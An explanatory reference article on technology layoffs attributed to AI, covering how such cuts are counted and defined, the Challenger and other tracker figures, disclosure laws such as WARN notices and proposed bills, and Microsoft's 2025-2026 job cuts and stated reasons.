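# Technology company layoffs attributed to AI and automation

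## What would it mean for AI to cause a layoff?

Since 2025, large technology companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle have cut tens of thousands of jobs while spending heavily on artificial intelligence (AI). Some have named AI as a reason. A layoff is AI-attributed if the employer publicly names AI as a reason for it, whatever the real cause. Critics call it AI washing when a company attributes to AI cuts it made for other reasons. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work, counted 142,393 announced US job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. It is harder to establish how many of those jobs AI actually eliminated, partly because the companies hold the facts and partly because people mean different things by "caused".

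Technology companies hired quickly during the pandemic and began cutting staff in late 2022. US employers of all kinds announced 76,835 job cuts in November 2022 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). OpenAI released ChatGPT only on the last day of that month, so generative AI can hardly explain the start of the cuts. Another wave came in 2025, with Microsoft and Amazon among the companies cutting, and that October's total was the highest for the month since 2003. *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported that Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, mentioned both AI and a correction after pandemic hiring. In 2026, announced cuts fell across the economy but rose in technology. AI was the reason employers gave most often from March to July. They rarely cited it in early autumn but did so again in November, when consumer-goods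 makers and insurers were citing it too.

### Layoffs, attrition and avoided hiring

A layoff is a dismissal that happens because the employer eliminates the job, not because of anything the worker did. Attrition means shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave. A support department of 100 that loses ten people a year to resignation and retirement shrinks to 80 in two years without dismissing anyone. Avoided hiring, meaning jobs a company would have filled if not for automation, is even harder to see.

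Layoff counts leave out the other ways a company can come to employ fewer people. Goldman Sachs's tally of AI layoffs includes only cuts where a company announced layoffs and named AI. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the tally therefore misses hiring freezes, vacancies that are never posted and teams that shrink through attrition.

Official statistics have a similar gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* describes a national survey of labour turnover that counts a resignation as a "quit" whether or not the employer replaces the worker. A vacancy counts as a job opening only if a specific position exists, the job could start within 30 days and the employer is recruiting from outside. A post that managers decided never to create meets none of those conditions. The official category of "layoffs and discharges"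 is also wider than layoffs as defined here, since it includes firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs.

The number of layoffs could differ widely from the number of people AI leaves out of work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a small labour market of 250 posts in which firms can hire people or AI workers costing 70% of a human wage. On average, 12.2 fewer people were in work than in the same simulation without AI. When dismissals were ruled out, employment still fell by 5.0 people, because AI workers filled openings that people would otherwise have taken. A count of dismissals would therefore miss about two-fifths of the loss. It could also overstate the harm, because firms in the model dismissed about 22 people per run and 94% of them found work again at some point. The prices and hiring rules are assumptions, so the proportions are not estimates for the real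 economy, but both kinds of error can occur there too.

Some economists think most of AI's real effect is on hiring. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring, but that she did not find the big layoff announcements credible (The Irish Times, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Congress has not passed, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter. They would separately report recently occupied positions that they had decided not to fill because of AI. This second figure would include positions left empty through attrition but not new positions that a company never opened, since the bill covers only positions that someone had held. An early version of SB 951, a California bill on layoff notices,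 also listed a "technological cessation in hiring" separately from "technological displacement", according to a California Legislature analysis.

### The counterfactual test

The usual way to test whether AI caused a layoff is to ask whether the company would have cut the same job at the same time without AI. If it would not have, AI was a cause. Lawyers call this a but-for test.

Saying that a layoff would not have happened "without AI" could refer only to the company's own AI systems, or to the whole AI boom, including the investors and competitors who respond to it. Many of the software companies that made cuts in 2026 had seen their share prices fall in an AI-driven sell-off and wanted to shift towards the technology, according to The Irish Times. Without the boom, some of those cuts might not have happened, even where no AI system had taken over anyone's work. The wider reading is more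 useful, as long as one also asks separately whether an AI system now does the work of the person laid off.

The words "at this time" matter as well. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that automation disrupts employment little in a healthy economy and much more in a slowdown. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk or machine operator, dropped in each of the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. A company may keep a job for two years after software has made it unnecessary, then cut it when sales drop. The downturn determines when the company cuts the job, but the company never refills it because of automation. Whether the company later refilled the job is therefore worth checking.

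The test also fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a company hired too many recruiters in 2021 and has since bought software that does much of their work. It would have cut recruiters even without the software, and it might have cut them even without the overhiring. Applied strictly, the test implies that neither caused the layoffs, which is absurd. It is more sensible to say that both contributed, and that any exact "AI share" is partly a matter of convention.

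### Routes to a cut

AI can cause a layoff most directly through substitution, when an AI system or robot does work that belonged to the removed post. *AI and the Economy* (2026) states that firms tend to replace labour where AI performs tasks at lower cost or with higher quality. How far they go depends on relative cost, output quality, regulation, customer acceptance and how routine the tasks are. A layoff can remove a whole post even when AI does only some of its tasks. If three people do the same amount of work and software takes over a third of each person's work, a company can lay off one of them and divide the remaining work between the other two. AI has then replaced a full post's worth of work, although it could not have done any of the three jobs alone.

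An anticipatory cut removes a job because managers expect AI to do the work later. The consultancy Forrester argues in *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* that many permanent staffing decisions rest on limited pilots and theoretical promises. Such cuts can be hard to distinguish from substitution. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that a much smaller team, "using the tools we're building", could do more. His statement does not show how much of the work the tools were already doing.

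Companies also cut staff to free money for AI. In the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, distinguishes this from replacing workers with AI. His example is Meta, which was reportedly planning to lay off up to 20% of its workforce while committing $600 billion to building data centres and recruiting AI researchers. The software company Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI". Andy Challenger said in April 2026 that money for jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the individual jobs.

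The remaining routes don't require AI. Delayering removes levels of management, usually to save money or speed up decisions. Correcting overhiring means cutting staff the company hired beyond its lasting need, here mainly between 2020 and 2022. Closing a product removes the jobs attached to it. AI can still contribute to any of these. Meta was redirecting money from its metaverse division towards AI devices when it cut 1,000 jobs there in January 2026, although the cuts look like the winding down of a weak business.

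Published tallies do not handle layoffs with several causes well. Challenger, Gray & Christmas's *Challenger Report* (2025) lists restructuring, closings and AI as separate reasons, so the category for such a layoff may depend on how the employer worded its announcement.

### An invented example

The following company and its figures are invented. It cuts 1,000 posts, and its managers know exactly why they removed each one.

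| Reason for the cut | Posts | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system now does the work | 150 | 150 (15%) |
| Managers expect an AI system to do the work | 250 | 400 (40%) |
| The company wants the money for AI investment | 200 | 600 (60%) |
| The company is removing levels of management | 300 | 900 |
| The company has closed a product | 100 | 1,000 |

Counting only work that an AI system does today puts the AI share of the layoffs at 15%. Including cuts based on managers' expectations of AI raises it to 40%, and adding the posts cut to pay for AI raises it to 60%. These figures rest on the same facts and differ only in what they count as caused by AI. If the company's press release gives AI as the reason for the whole programme, a tally based on employers' stated reasons could reach 100%.

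On its wider reading, the counterfactual test attributes 60% of the cuts to AI only if all 600 of those posts would otherwise have survived. If 100 of the 250 anticipatory cuts were surplus hires from 2021 whom the company was about to dismiss anyway, the share falls to 50%. If instead the company closed its product because customers had moved to a rival's chatbot, the 100 posts lost in the closure also count, and the share rises from 60% to 70%, even though no system inside the company replaced anyone in those posts.

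Legal definitions produce the same range of counts. In June 2026, California's SB 951 covered layoffs of 50 or more workers within 30 days "caused in whole" by AI or other automation, according to an attorney analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026). Under that definition, the invented company would report at most the 150. The Senate bill's phrase "substantially due to" could arguably include some of the 250. New York asks employers only whether technological innovation or automation contributed to a layoff, so a single ticked box would apply to the whole notice.

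### What each kind of evidence can show

Outsiders never see a table like that one. They have to work from company statements, counts of job cuts, company finances and employment data.

Company statements are the most direct evidence of motive, since managers know why they chose to cut a particular job. They are most useful when they name a system, a task and a team, because outsiders can then check whether the system exists and whether the company later rehires. Outsiders can't check a general reference to efficiency from AI. The people making these statements also have an interest in how investors react. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, believes that companies announced many of the cuts to "impress" investors. Employees' accounts can also help. A former Oracle strategist told the Financial Times that the company had pressed staff to use AI and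 was training something that would replace them. Her account is good evidence of what managers asked her to do, but weaker evidence that the system then did her job.

The Challenger figures show the scale and timing of layoffs, but they record the reasons employers give and do not independently measure what drove each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) stresses. *GAGI* (2026), a paper proposing a new index of economic welfare, adds that the figures cover announced cuts, not completed ones, and that AI became a separate category only in May 2023. Any earlier cuts due to AI were recorded under other categories. Some announcements also cover cuts planned over several years. Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, which leaves time for some of the reduction to come from retirements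 and resignations.

A WARN notice, the advance notice of a mass layoff that US law requires from larger employers, is firmer evidence that a particular cut is going ahead. According to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025), the federal rule applies to employers with at least 100 staff who lay off 50 or more at one location, so it does not cover smaller or scattered cuts. The notices have so far revealed little about causes. New York added a question about automation to its notice form in March 2025. The National Law Review found that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. The forms alone cannot show whether AI played no part in any of those cuts or employers did not report it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's version in September 2026, but it does not take effect until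 July 2027.

Company finances can help test some explanations for a layoff. Falling revenue beforehand makes ordinary cost cutting more plausible. A shrinking payroll alongside rising capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is consistent with staff cuts paying for AI. But company accounts do not show whether a saved salary funded a particular purchase, or whether the technology works. Angelo (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, in which 80% of the companies had reduced their workforces and the reductions showed no correlation with higher returns. The cuts may have had little to do with what AI could do, or the AI projects may have been too new to produce returns.

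Of these sources, only employment data can capture attrition and avoided hiring, because they track how many people work in an occupation and how many are hired. Researchers typically compare occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. If employment falls faster in exposed occupations, AI may be the cause, but so may anything else that affected those occupations at the same time. Programmers, for example, were highly exposed to AI and had also been in heavy demand during the pandemic boom. The data are also too coarse to judge a single employer. US employers laid off or discharged about 1.6 million people in September 2026, and the invented company's 1,000 layoffs would be less than 0.1% of that total. An AI system could therefore have taken over the work of 150 people at one firm even if national data show no effect from AI.

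## How many technology layoffs do employers attribute to AI?

The most widely quoted count comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers attributed 54,836 announced US job cuts to AI in 2025, or 4.5% of the year's 1,206,374, according to its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). In the first eleven months of 2026, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts for all reasons over those eleven months, more than any other industry.

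Neither of the 2026 figures is the number of technology layoffs that employers attribute to AI. The 142,393 includes cuts at insurers, payment companies and consumer-goods makers, and Challenger's monthly tables list cuts by industry and by reason without combining the two. From the tables, the share of technology cuts attributed to AI can be no more than 72%. That limit assumes that every AI-attributed cut up to October was at a technology company and that every technology cut in November was due to AI. The real share must be lower because some of those AI cuts were in other industries, but the published figures don't show how much lower.

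### What Challenger counts as a job cut

Challenger collects announcements by US employers and sorts the cuts by industry, place and the reason the employer gives. CME Group (2026), a futures exchange operator, describes the underlying material as mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Challenger counts each cut under only one reason, so the counts by reason for May 2026 add up to that month's total of 97,006.

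According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), layoffs are classified by the employer's stated primary reason, and the results are conservative. The count does miss layoffs at companies that automate work without saying so, but AI washing, in which employers attribute layoffs to AI when they have other reasons, would inflate it.

A "job cut" in this count is also a broader category than a layoff. According to CME Group, it can include closing a vacant position or withdrawing an earlier plan to hire. Meta cancelled hiring for 6,000 open roles in April 2026, which could count even though nobody lost a job. The totals also include early retirement offers and jobs that a company intends to remove through attrition. Some companies announce only a range. However, the count misses jobs that a company removes in small batches over a long period.

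Some announced cuts never happen, or happen later than planned. Verizon's chief executive said in autumn 2025 that the company would soon lay off 13,000 employees. Its workforce shrank by 10,300 in the last three months of the year, according to figures from the trade publication Light Reading in IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025).

Job cuts linked to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's programme to shrink the federal government, made up more than a quarter of the 2025 total and so lowered AI's share that year. Without those cuts and their knock-on effects, AI's share for 2025 would be 6.1% instead of 4.5%, which still leaves most of the rise to 21% in 2026.

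Employers named AI as a reason for layoffs more often in 2026 than in 2025, but some of the apparent increase may come from clearer wording in their announcements or a change in how Challenger sorted them. In 2025, Challenger listed 20,219 cuts separately under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) labels the line "Technological Update (automation)" and lists only 1,353 cuts under it for the year so far. If all the "possibly AI" cuts were counted as AI, the 2025 AI total would be 75,055, and the figure for January to November 2026 would be 1.9 times the 2025 total instead of the published 2.6 times.

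### Why the monthly figure swings

Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, the highest monthly figure since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. The figure had fallen to 1,265 by October. The table draws on the firm's monthly reports, but its AI numbers for January to March are estimates based on percentages in Eastern Mirror's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026). The combined figure for August and September is the running total minus the other months.

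| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | about 15,300 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
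| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The fall between May and October reflects which companies announced cuts and how they explained them more than what AI could do, since AI systems did not get worse over that period. April and May account for 42% of the cuts attributed to AI in the eleven months.

A single employer can account for most of the layoffs attributed to AI in a month. Block announced its 4,000 cuts on 26 February. If Challenger counted all of them as AI layoffs in February, they make up about 85% of the month's AI total.

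The *October Challenger Report* (2025) from Challenger, Gray & Christmas lists 31,039 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in October 2025. That was 57% of the year's AI total. In December, employers attributed 142 cuts to AI. John Challenger, the firm's chief executive, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that October had brought "mega-layoffs" of a size not seen since 2020, with 48,000 cuts at the delivery company UPS and potentially 30,000 at Amazon. Amazon at first announced 14,000. If the firm classified Amazon's cuts under AI, those 14,000 would be 45% of October's AI figure, and the 30,000 would be nearly all of it. The firm's tables do not name the employers behind each reason, so outsiders can't check how it classified them.

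The rebound in November 2026 may come largely from two companies, Procter & Gamble and Allstate. Consumer-goods makers announced 16,807 cuts, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Ohio had 15,790 cuts, the most of any state, and many of them probably come from Procter & Gamble's 2030 plan, since the company is based there and Challenger assigns a cut either to the place of the layoff or to the company's head office. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate was among those citing AI. Many of the 20,992 posts in November's AI total may not disappear for years, so the total doesn't show how many people AI put out of work that month.

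Blumenfeld's totals and those in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) imply that technology companies still announced about 22,500 job cuts from August to October. Employers in all industries attributed only 8,688 cuts to AI in those three months, so at least three-fifths of the technology cuts must have had another stated reason or none. The same comparison gives no minimum for May, when AI-attributed cuts across all industries slightly outnumbered all technology cuts.

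AI's rank among the reasons also depends on the period. AI led in each month from March to July, but over the first four months of 2026 employers attributed more cuts to market and economic conditions (53,058, according to CBS News, 2026) than to AI (49,135).

### Why other counts give different shares

The currency broker RationalFX put AI's share much higher. Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports 78,557 technology layoffs from January to April 2026 and attributes 37,638 of them (47.9%) to AI and workflow automation. Challenger's figures imply an AI share of about 13% for January to March, and its share for January to May was 22%. Tech Jacks Solutions calls RationalFX's share nearly double Challenger's, but that is true only of Challenger's share for March.

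The percentages differ mostly because RationalFX divides by technology layoffs, whereas Challenger divides by all US job cuts, including those at hospitals, schools and shops. Their counts of AI-attributed cuts are much closer, at 37,638 worldwide for RationalFX and about 27,600 in the United States for Challenger. Tom's Hardware reports that just over 76% of the technology layoffs were in the United States. If AI accounted for the same share of technology layoffs there as elsewhere, RationalFX's count would include about 28,600 US cuts, close to Challenger's figure.

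Challenger counted about 52,000 cuts announced by US technology companies in the first quarter. If all of the 27,600 cuts attributed to AI had been at technology companies, AI's share of technology cuts would have been 53%. Challenger's data are therefore compatible with a share of 47.9%, but also with a much lower one.

The coding rules explain some of the rest, though RationalFX's rule is unclear. The phrase "workflow automation" suggests that it includes software Challenger might count under its technological-update category. Tech Jacks Solutions guesses that RationalFX also counts cuts at companies where adopting AI is a documented priority, even if the employer did not attribute the cuts to AI. That would be a large difference, since nearly every big technology company now has such a priority.

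An earlier count, apparently from the same broker, makes a looser rule more plausible. IEEE ComSoc reports that technology companies worldwide had cut about 184,000 jobs in 2025 by 21 October, and that 50,184 of them (27.3%) were directly related to AI and automation tools. Challenger had recorded only 17,375 AI-attributed cuts in the United States by the end of September, across all industries. US-based companies made about two-thirds of the cuts in the wider count, so geography cannot explain the nearly threefold difference. Adding all 20,219 of Challenger's "possibly AI" cuts would account for much of that difference.

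The same article shows how much the count can depend on how a few employers' layoffs are classified. It links Microsoft's 19,215 layoffs to the company's decision to prioritise AI investment, and Accenture's 11,000 to a shift towards automation. Tata Consultancy Services cut 12,000 posts because of AI and "evolving client demands". Salesforce cut 5,000, many of them in customer service, where AI agents now handle much of the work. Together, the four companies' cuts total 47,215. A count limited to jobs whose work is now done by an AI system might include part of the Salesforce figure and exclude most of Microsoft's.

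Many of the counts that journalists quote are based on Layoffs.fyi, a website that Roger Lee, a technology entrepreneur, has run since 2020. It lists layoffs at technology companies around the world from press reports and company statements, with the number of people, the date and a link to the source. It does not classify layoffs by cause, so any "AI share" based on it depends on how someone later sorted the entries. The site recorded 81,747 layoffs at 83 companies in the first quarter of 2026, according to an Investor's Business Daily article that a reader posted beneath the IEEE ComSoc piece. That is close to RationalFX's total and, as expected for a worldwide list, well above Challenger's 52,000.

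These trackers rely on estimates when a company does not announce a number. Oracle began dismissing staff on 31 March 2026. Tom's Hardware put its cuts at more than 10,000, while the Nashville Business Journal estimated 20,000 to 30,000. The difference could be as large as 25% of Layoffs.fyi's total for the quarter. Lists of "layoffs" can also include attrition. IEEE ComSoc's list includes 5,000 cuts over three years at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, but the company expects about 2,000 of those people to leave voluntarily.

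Other trackers have larger totals than Challenger. Gonzales (2026), in *Tech Layoffs 2026*, counted 196,000 affected technology workers by 23 October, compared with about 171,500 announced US technology cuts in Challenger's data through the end of that month. Duarte (2025), in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, counts only layoffs where someone directly named AI or automation as a driver. As of the 2 October 2026 update, the list had passed 170,000 people for the year, while Challenger's AI total was about 120,000. Duarte draws on earnings calls and media reports as well as company disclosures, so a chief executive's remark to investors in July could put a layoff from May on the list even if the layoff announcement did not mention AI.

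None of these counts measures whether AI took over the work. Employers' statements are consistent with attributing between a quarter and a half of technology layoffs in the first part of 2026 to AI. The range is wide because no published source lists every cut with its industry, the employer's exact words and the reason assigned to it.

### Announced cuts and official statistics

The United States has no official count of layoffs attributed to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics survey does not record the reasons for layoffs. It estimated about 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in September 2026, 37 times the number of cuts that Challenger recorded that month. AI-attributed cuts averaged about 12,900 a month from January to November, or 0.8% of the survey's September total, and reached 2.4% of that total in May, the record month.

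Those percentages indicate scale, but they do not measure AI's share of all layoffs because the two sources count different things. For example, if an employer replaces three clerks with software and issues no press release, the official figure includes those layoffs but Challenger's does not.

Comparing announcements with the unemployment rate has a similar problem, because the AI-attributed cuts are too few to change the rate much. A report from the office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, placed Challenger's October 2025 total next to official data for September, when employers added 119,000 jobs and unemployment rose to 4.4%. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, although employers had named AI far more often in the meantime. The lower rate does not show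 that the AI-attributed cuts were fictitious. The US labour force has about 170 million people, so if all 142,393 cuts had happened and nobody affected had found other work, the unemployment rate would have been less than a tenth of a percentage point higher.

### What employers must tell the government

WARN notices avoid some of these problems because they concern particular jobs at a particular site. Federal rules normally require an employer to give 60 days' notice to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. The notice to the state gives the site's address, whether the cuts are permanent, the date of the first dismissals, and the number of people affected in each job title. The job titles show whether cuts at individual companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, fell on programmers, managers or recruiters. Federal rules do not require the employer to explain why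 it is cutting the jobs, though it must explain a notice period shorter than 60 days.

New York requires employers with at least 50 full-time staff to give 90 days' notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a question on whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job losses. Employers that answer yes must name the technology, such as AI or robotics. A little over a year later, no employer had answered yes. That included Amazon, even though its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said in June 2025 that he expected generative AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce.

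That result is striking because employers were often naming AI elsewhere. Challenger counted 109,030 announced cuts in New York in 2025. If the national AI share of 4.5% had applied there, employers would have attributed about 5,000 of them to AI. The true number may well be lower, since many of the companies that name AI are technology firms based on the West Coast, and a small or gradual cut may not require a notice. Even so, geography alone does not easily explain a complete absence.

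Employers can answer no to the question even when their layoffs are connected to AI. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres has not automated their work, and one that expects AI to take over next year can say that no automation has happened yet. The form also relies on the employer's own judgement, as a press release does, and a company may have different incentives when writing to a regulator than when addressing investors. The lack of positive answers is better evidence that employers were unwilling to state formally what some had implied in public than that AI replaced nobody.

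The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would replace the yes-or-no question with numbers. Companies would report how many layoffs, unfilled posts, hires and retrained workers were due to AI, and the Department of Labor would publish the results. Because the reports would cover layoffs that had already happened, they would avoid the uncertainty of plans that stretch to 2030 or never happen. Employers would still have to decide which layoffs were "substantially due to" AI, and a company that wanted to report few could interpret that phrase narrowly.

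The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Until California's law takes effect in July 2027, New York's form is the main legal test of what employers will say about automation.

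## What did Microsoft cut in 2025, and what reasons did it give?

Microsoft laid off about 15,300 people, or 6.7% of its workforce, in three rounds between May and July 2025. It said it wanted fewer layers of management. Its executives were also describing how much code AI wrote and how much money it saved the company, and many observers suspected that AI had replaced the laid-off workers. Microsoft did not give that reason in 2025, and it denied replacing people with AI when it cut another 4,800 jobs in July 2026.

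### The rounds

| Date | What Microsoft did | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Dismissals for poor performance | Fewer than 2,280 | Under 1% |
| 13 May 2025 | Layoffs | About 6,000 | 2.6% |
| June 2025 | Layoffs at headquarters | About 300 | 0.1% |
| 2 July 2025 | Layoffs | About 9,000 | 3.9% |
| April 2026 | Voluntary retirement offer | About 8,750 eligible | 4% eligible |
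| 6 July 2026 | Layoffs | About 4,800 | 2.1% |
| 26 October 2026 | Voluntary exit offer | About 60,000 eligible | 27% eligible |

The May round cut jobs at every level of the company and at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Says It’s Cutting 6,000 Workers Across the Company* (2025). The largest round came in July, at the start of Microsoft's financial year.

Press reports usually put Microsoft's 2025 layoffs at more than 15,000, as *Satya Nadella on the 'enigma of success' in the age of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2025) did that July. Microsoft had announced larger single cuts before, laying off about 18,000 people in July 2014 and 10,000 in January 2023 (John, 2026, *Microsoft's 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*).

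Some trackers give a higher figure for 2025, such as the 19,215 in IEEE ComSoc's list. Part of the difference may be the January dismissals, which were not layoffs. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Microsoft axes 9,000 jobs as AI spending reshapes global priorities* puts these at less than 1% of staff, so including them would bring the total to no more than about 17,600, still at least 1,600 below the tracker's figure. The tracker may also have counted some people twice, for example by adding the nearly 2,000 May layoffs Microsoft reported to Washington state to the worldwide 6,000, which already included them. That is a guess, but 15,300 is the safer figure because it is the sum of the three rounds.

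### Which jobs Microsoft cut

The best evidence about which occupations Microsoft cut comes from Washington state, where it filed WARN notices. The May notices covered 1,985 posts, 1,510 of them at the Redmond headquarters, according to GuruFocus' *Microsoft (MSFT) Cuts 6,000 Jobs as Part of Management Restructuring* (2025). Software engineers made up 40% of the Washington cuts, and product and technical programme managers nearly 30%, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and LeadDev summarised. That is about 800 engineers and a little under 600 managers.

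An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) described worries that Microsoft's own code-writing products could reduce the number of programmers it needed. The layoff notices are weak evidence for that, because Microsoft develops much of its software in Washington and engineers would probably make up a large part of any broad layoff there. In June 2026, 77,000 of Microsoft's 223,000 employees (35%) worked in product research and development, according to its annual report, and the share is probably higher at headquarters. Showing that the company singled out engineers would require knowing what share of its Washington staff they were before the cuts.

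The notices do not clearly support the company's explanation either. A product manager decides what a product should do, and a technical programme manager coordinates the teams that build it. People in both jobs may manage no one, so cutting these jobs does not necessarily remove a layer of management. Some of the engineers may have managed other people, but the percentages do not show how many. The Washington notices also cover only about a third of the May round, and staff cut elsewhere may have had different jobs.

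In July, the cuts reached sales and other customer-facing staff and the Xbox gaming division, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft cancelled two games, Perfect Dark and Everwild, and closed the studio The Initiative. PPC Land reports that the layoffs also affected King, which makes Candy Crush, and ZeniMax Studios. Phil Spencer, then head of Xbox, told staff that the division would "end or decrease work in certain areas of the business" and focus on areas where it expected growth. The job cuts tied to the cancelled games appear to result from ordinary product closures. The reason for the sales cuts is less clear, since a company can shrink a sales team because it is reorganising, customers are buying different products, or software now handles some of the selling.

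### The reasons Microsoft gave for the layoffs

Microsoft began arguing for fewer layers of management before the layoffs. On an earnings call in April 2025, chief financial officer Amy Hood said the company was "increasing our agility by reducing layers with fewer managers". A spokesperson gave the same reason for the May round and added that the company was making organisational changes to succeed in a "dynamic marketplace". Microsoft repeated that phrase in July and also said it was streamlining its products, procedures and roles. Spencer told Xbox staff that they would follow the company's lead in removing management layers.

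According to LeadDev, a Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC that one objective of the May cuts was to remove layers of management. Outsiders could test this claim if they knew how many of the 15,300 people laid off were managers, or how many people reported to each manager before and after the cuts. Nobody can test the phrase about a dynamic marketplace, because it would fit almost any layoff. Financial distress is unlikely to explain the cuts as a whole, since Microsoft's quarterly net income had risen 18% to $25.8 billion.

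In a memo on 24 July 2025, *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*, chief executive Satya Nadella acknowledged that Microsoft had laid people off while it was thriving and its capital expenditure was at a record (Nadella, 2025). He called this "the enigma of success in an industry that has no franchise value", apparently meaning that a technology company can't rely on its past position. He wrote that Microsoft had to keep its existing business growing while creating new kinds of products with "new business models and a new production function".

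Economists use "production function" to describe how a business's output depends on inputs such as labour and equipment. A new one could mean that Microsoft needs fewer people for the same output, but Nadella did not say this explicitly. He named AI transformation as one of three priorities, alongside security and quality, and said that the shift to AI was changing how Microsoft organised its teams. The memo therefore presents AI as part of the background to the layoffs. Nadella did not write that AI was doing the work of those who had left, or that Microsoft had dismissed them because it expected AI to do so. Nor did he write that the company needed their salaries to pay for data centres, though readers could easily infer this from his mention of record investment. GeekWire (2025) reports that company leaders cited changing business priorities and a need for efficiency, and that the layoffs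 had caused discontent among staff.

### What executives said about AI

The remarks that most encouraged people to blame AI for the layoffs came two weeks before the May round. At a conference on 29 April 2025, Nadella told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in some of Microsoft's projects. Nadella was describing how far the company had adopted coding tools and did not offer the figure as a reason to cut jobs.

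Some later versions of the estimate are broader than the original. HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce* gives it as about 30% of all the company's code, not just the code in some projects, and attributes it to a different event, Microsoft's Build conference. Even the broader version would not mean that Microsoft needed 30% fewer engineers. Engineers also decide what to build, check code and fix faults, and some of the code that AI writes might not have been written otherwise. Still, the link between AI-written code and the layoffs was hard to ignore, because the Washington notices came two weeks after the original estimate and engineers were the largest group in them.

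A week after the July round, Bloomberg reported that Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, had told employees that AI had saved the company more than $500 million in its call centres over the previous year. Althoff came closer than Nadella to claiming that AI had replaced workers, because he referred to a particular kind of work and put a figure on the saving. But he was talking about productivity and did not give the saving as a reason for the layoffs.

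The saving might have come from shorter calls, from customers resolving problems without speaking to anyone, or from smaller contracts with outside firms that supply call-centre staff. Microsoft's layoff totals would not include any contractors' employees who lost work to AI. At an assumed cost of $50,000 a year for each agent, $500 million would pay for 10,000 jobs, more than Microsoft cut in July 2025. The number of jobs lost could be far lower if most of the saving came from handling more calls with the same staff.

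### The 2026 layoffs and exit offers

In April 2026, Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to US employees whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. The offer excluded some senior roles and sales staff on incentive plans, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) reported that about 7% of the US workforce, or 8,750 people, was eligible. Chief people officer Amy Coleman told staff that the company was moving with unusual urgency and had to simplify and trust its managers to sustain the pace. She later said that more than 30% of eligible employees had accepted, which is at least 2,600 people.

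Hood gave investors a similar explanation that month, saying headcount had fallen over the year as the company focused on "building high-performing teams that operate with pace and agility", according to Microsoft's transcript (2026). The investment site AllMind reports that she expected headcount to keep falling in the financial year to June 2027, and that Microsoft expected the retirement programme to cost $900 million.

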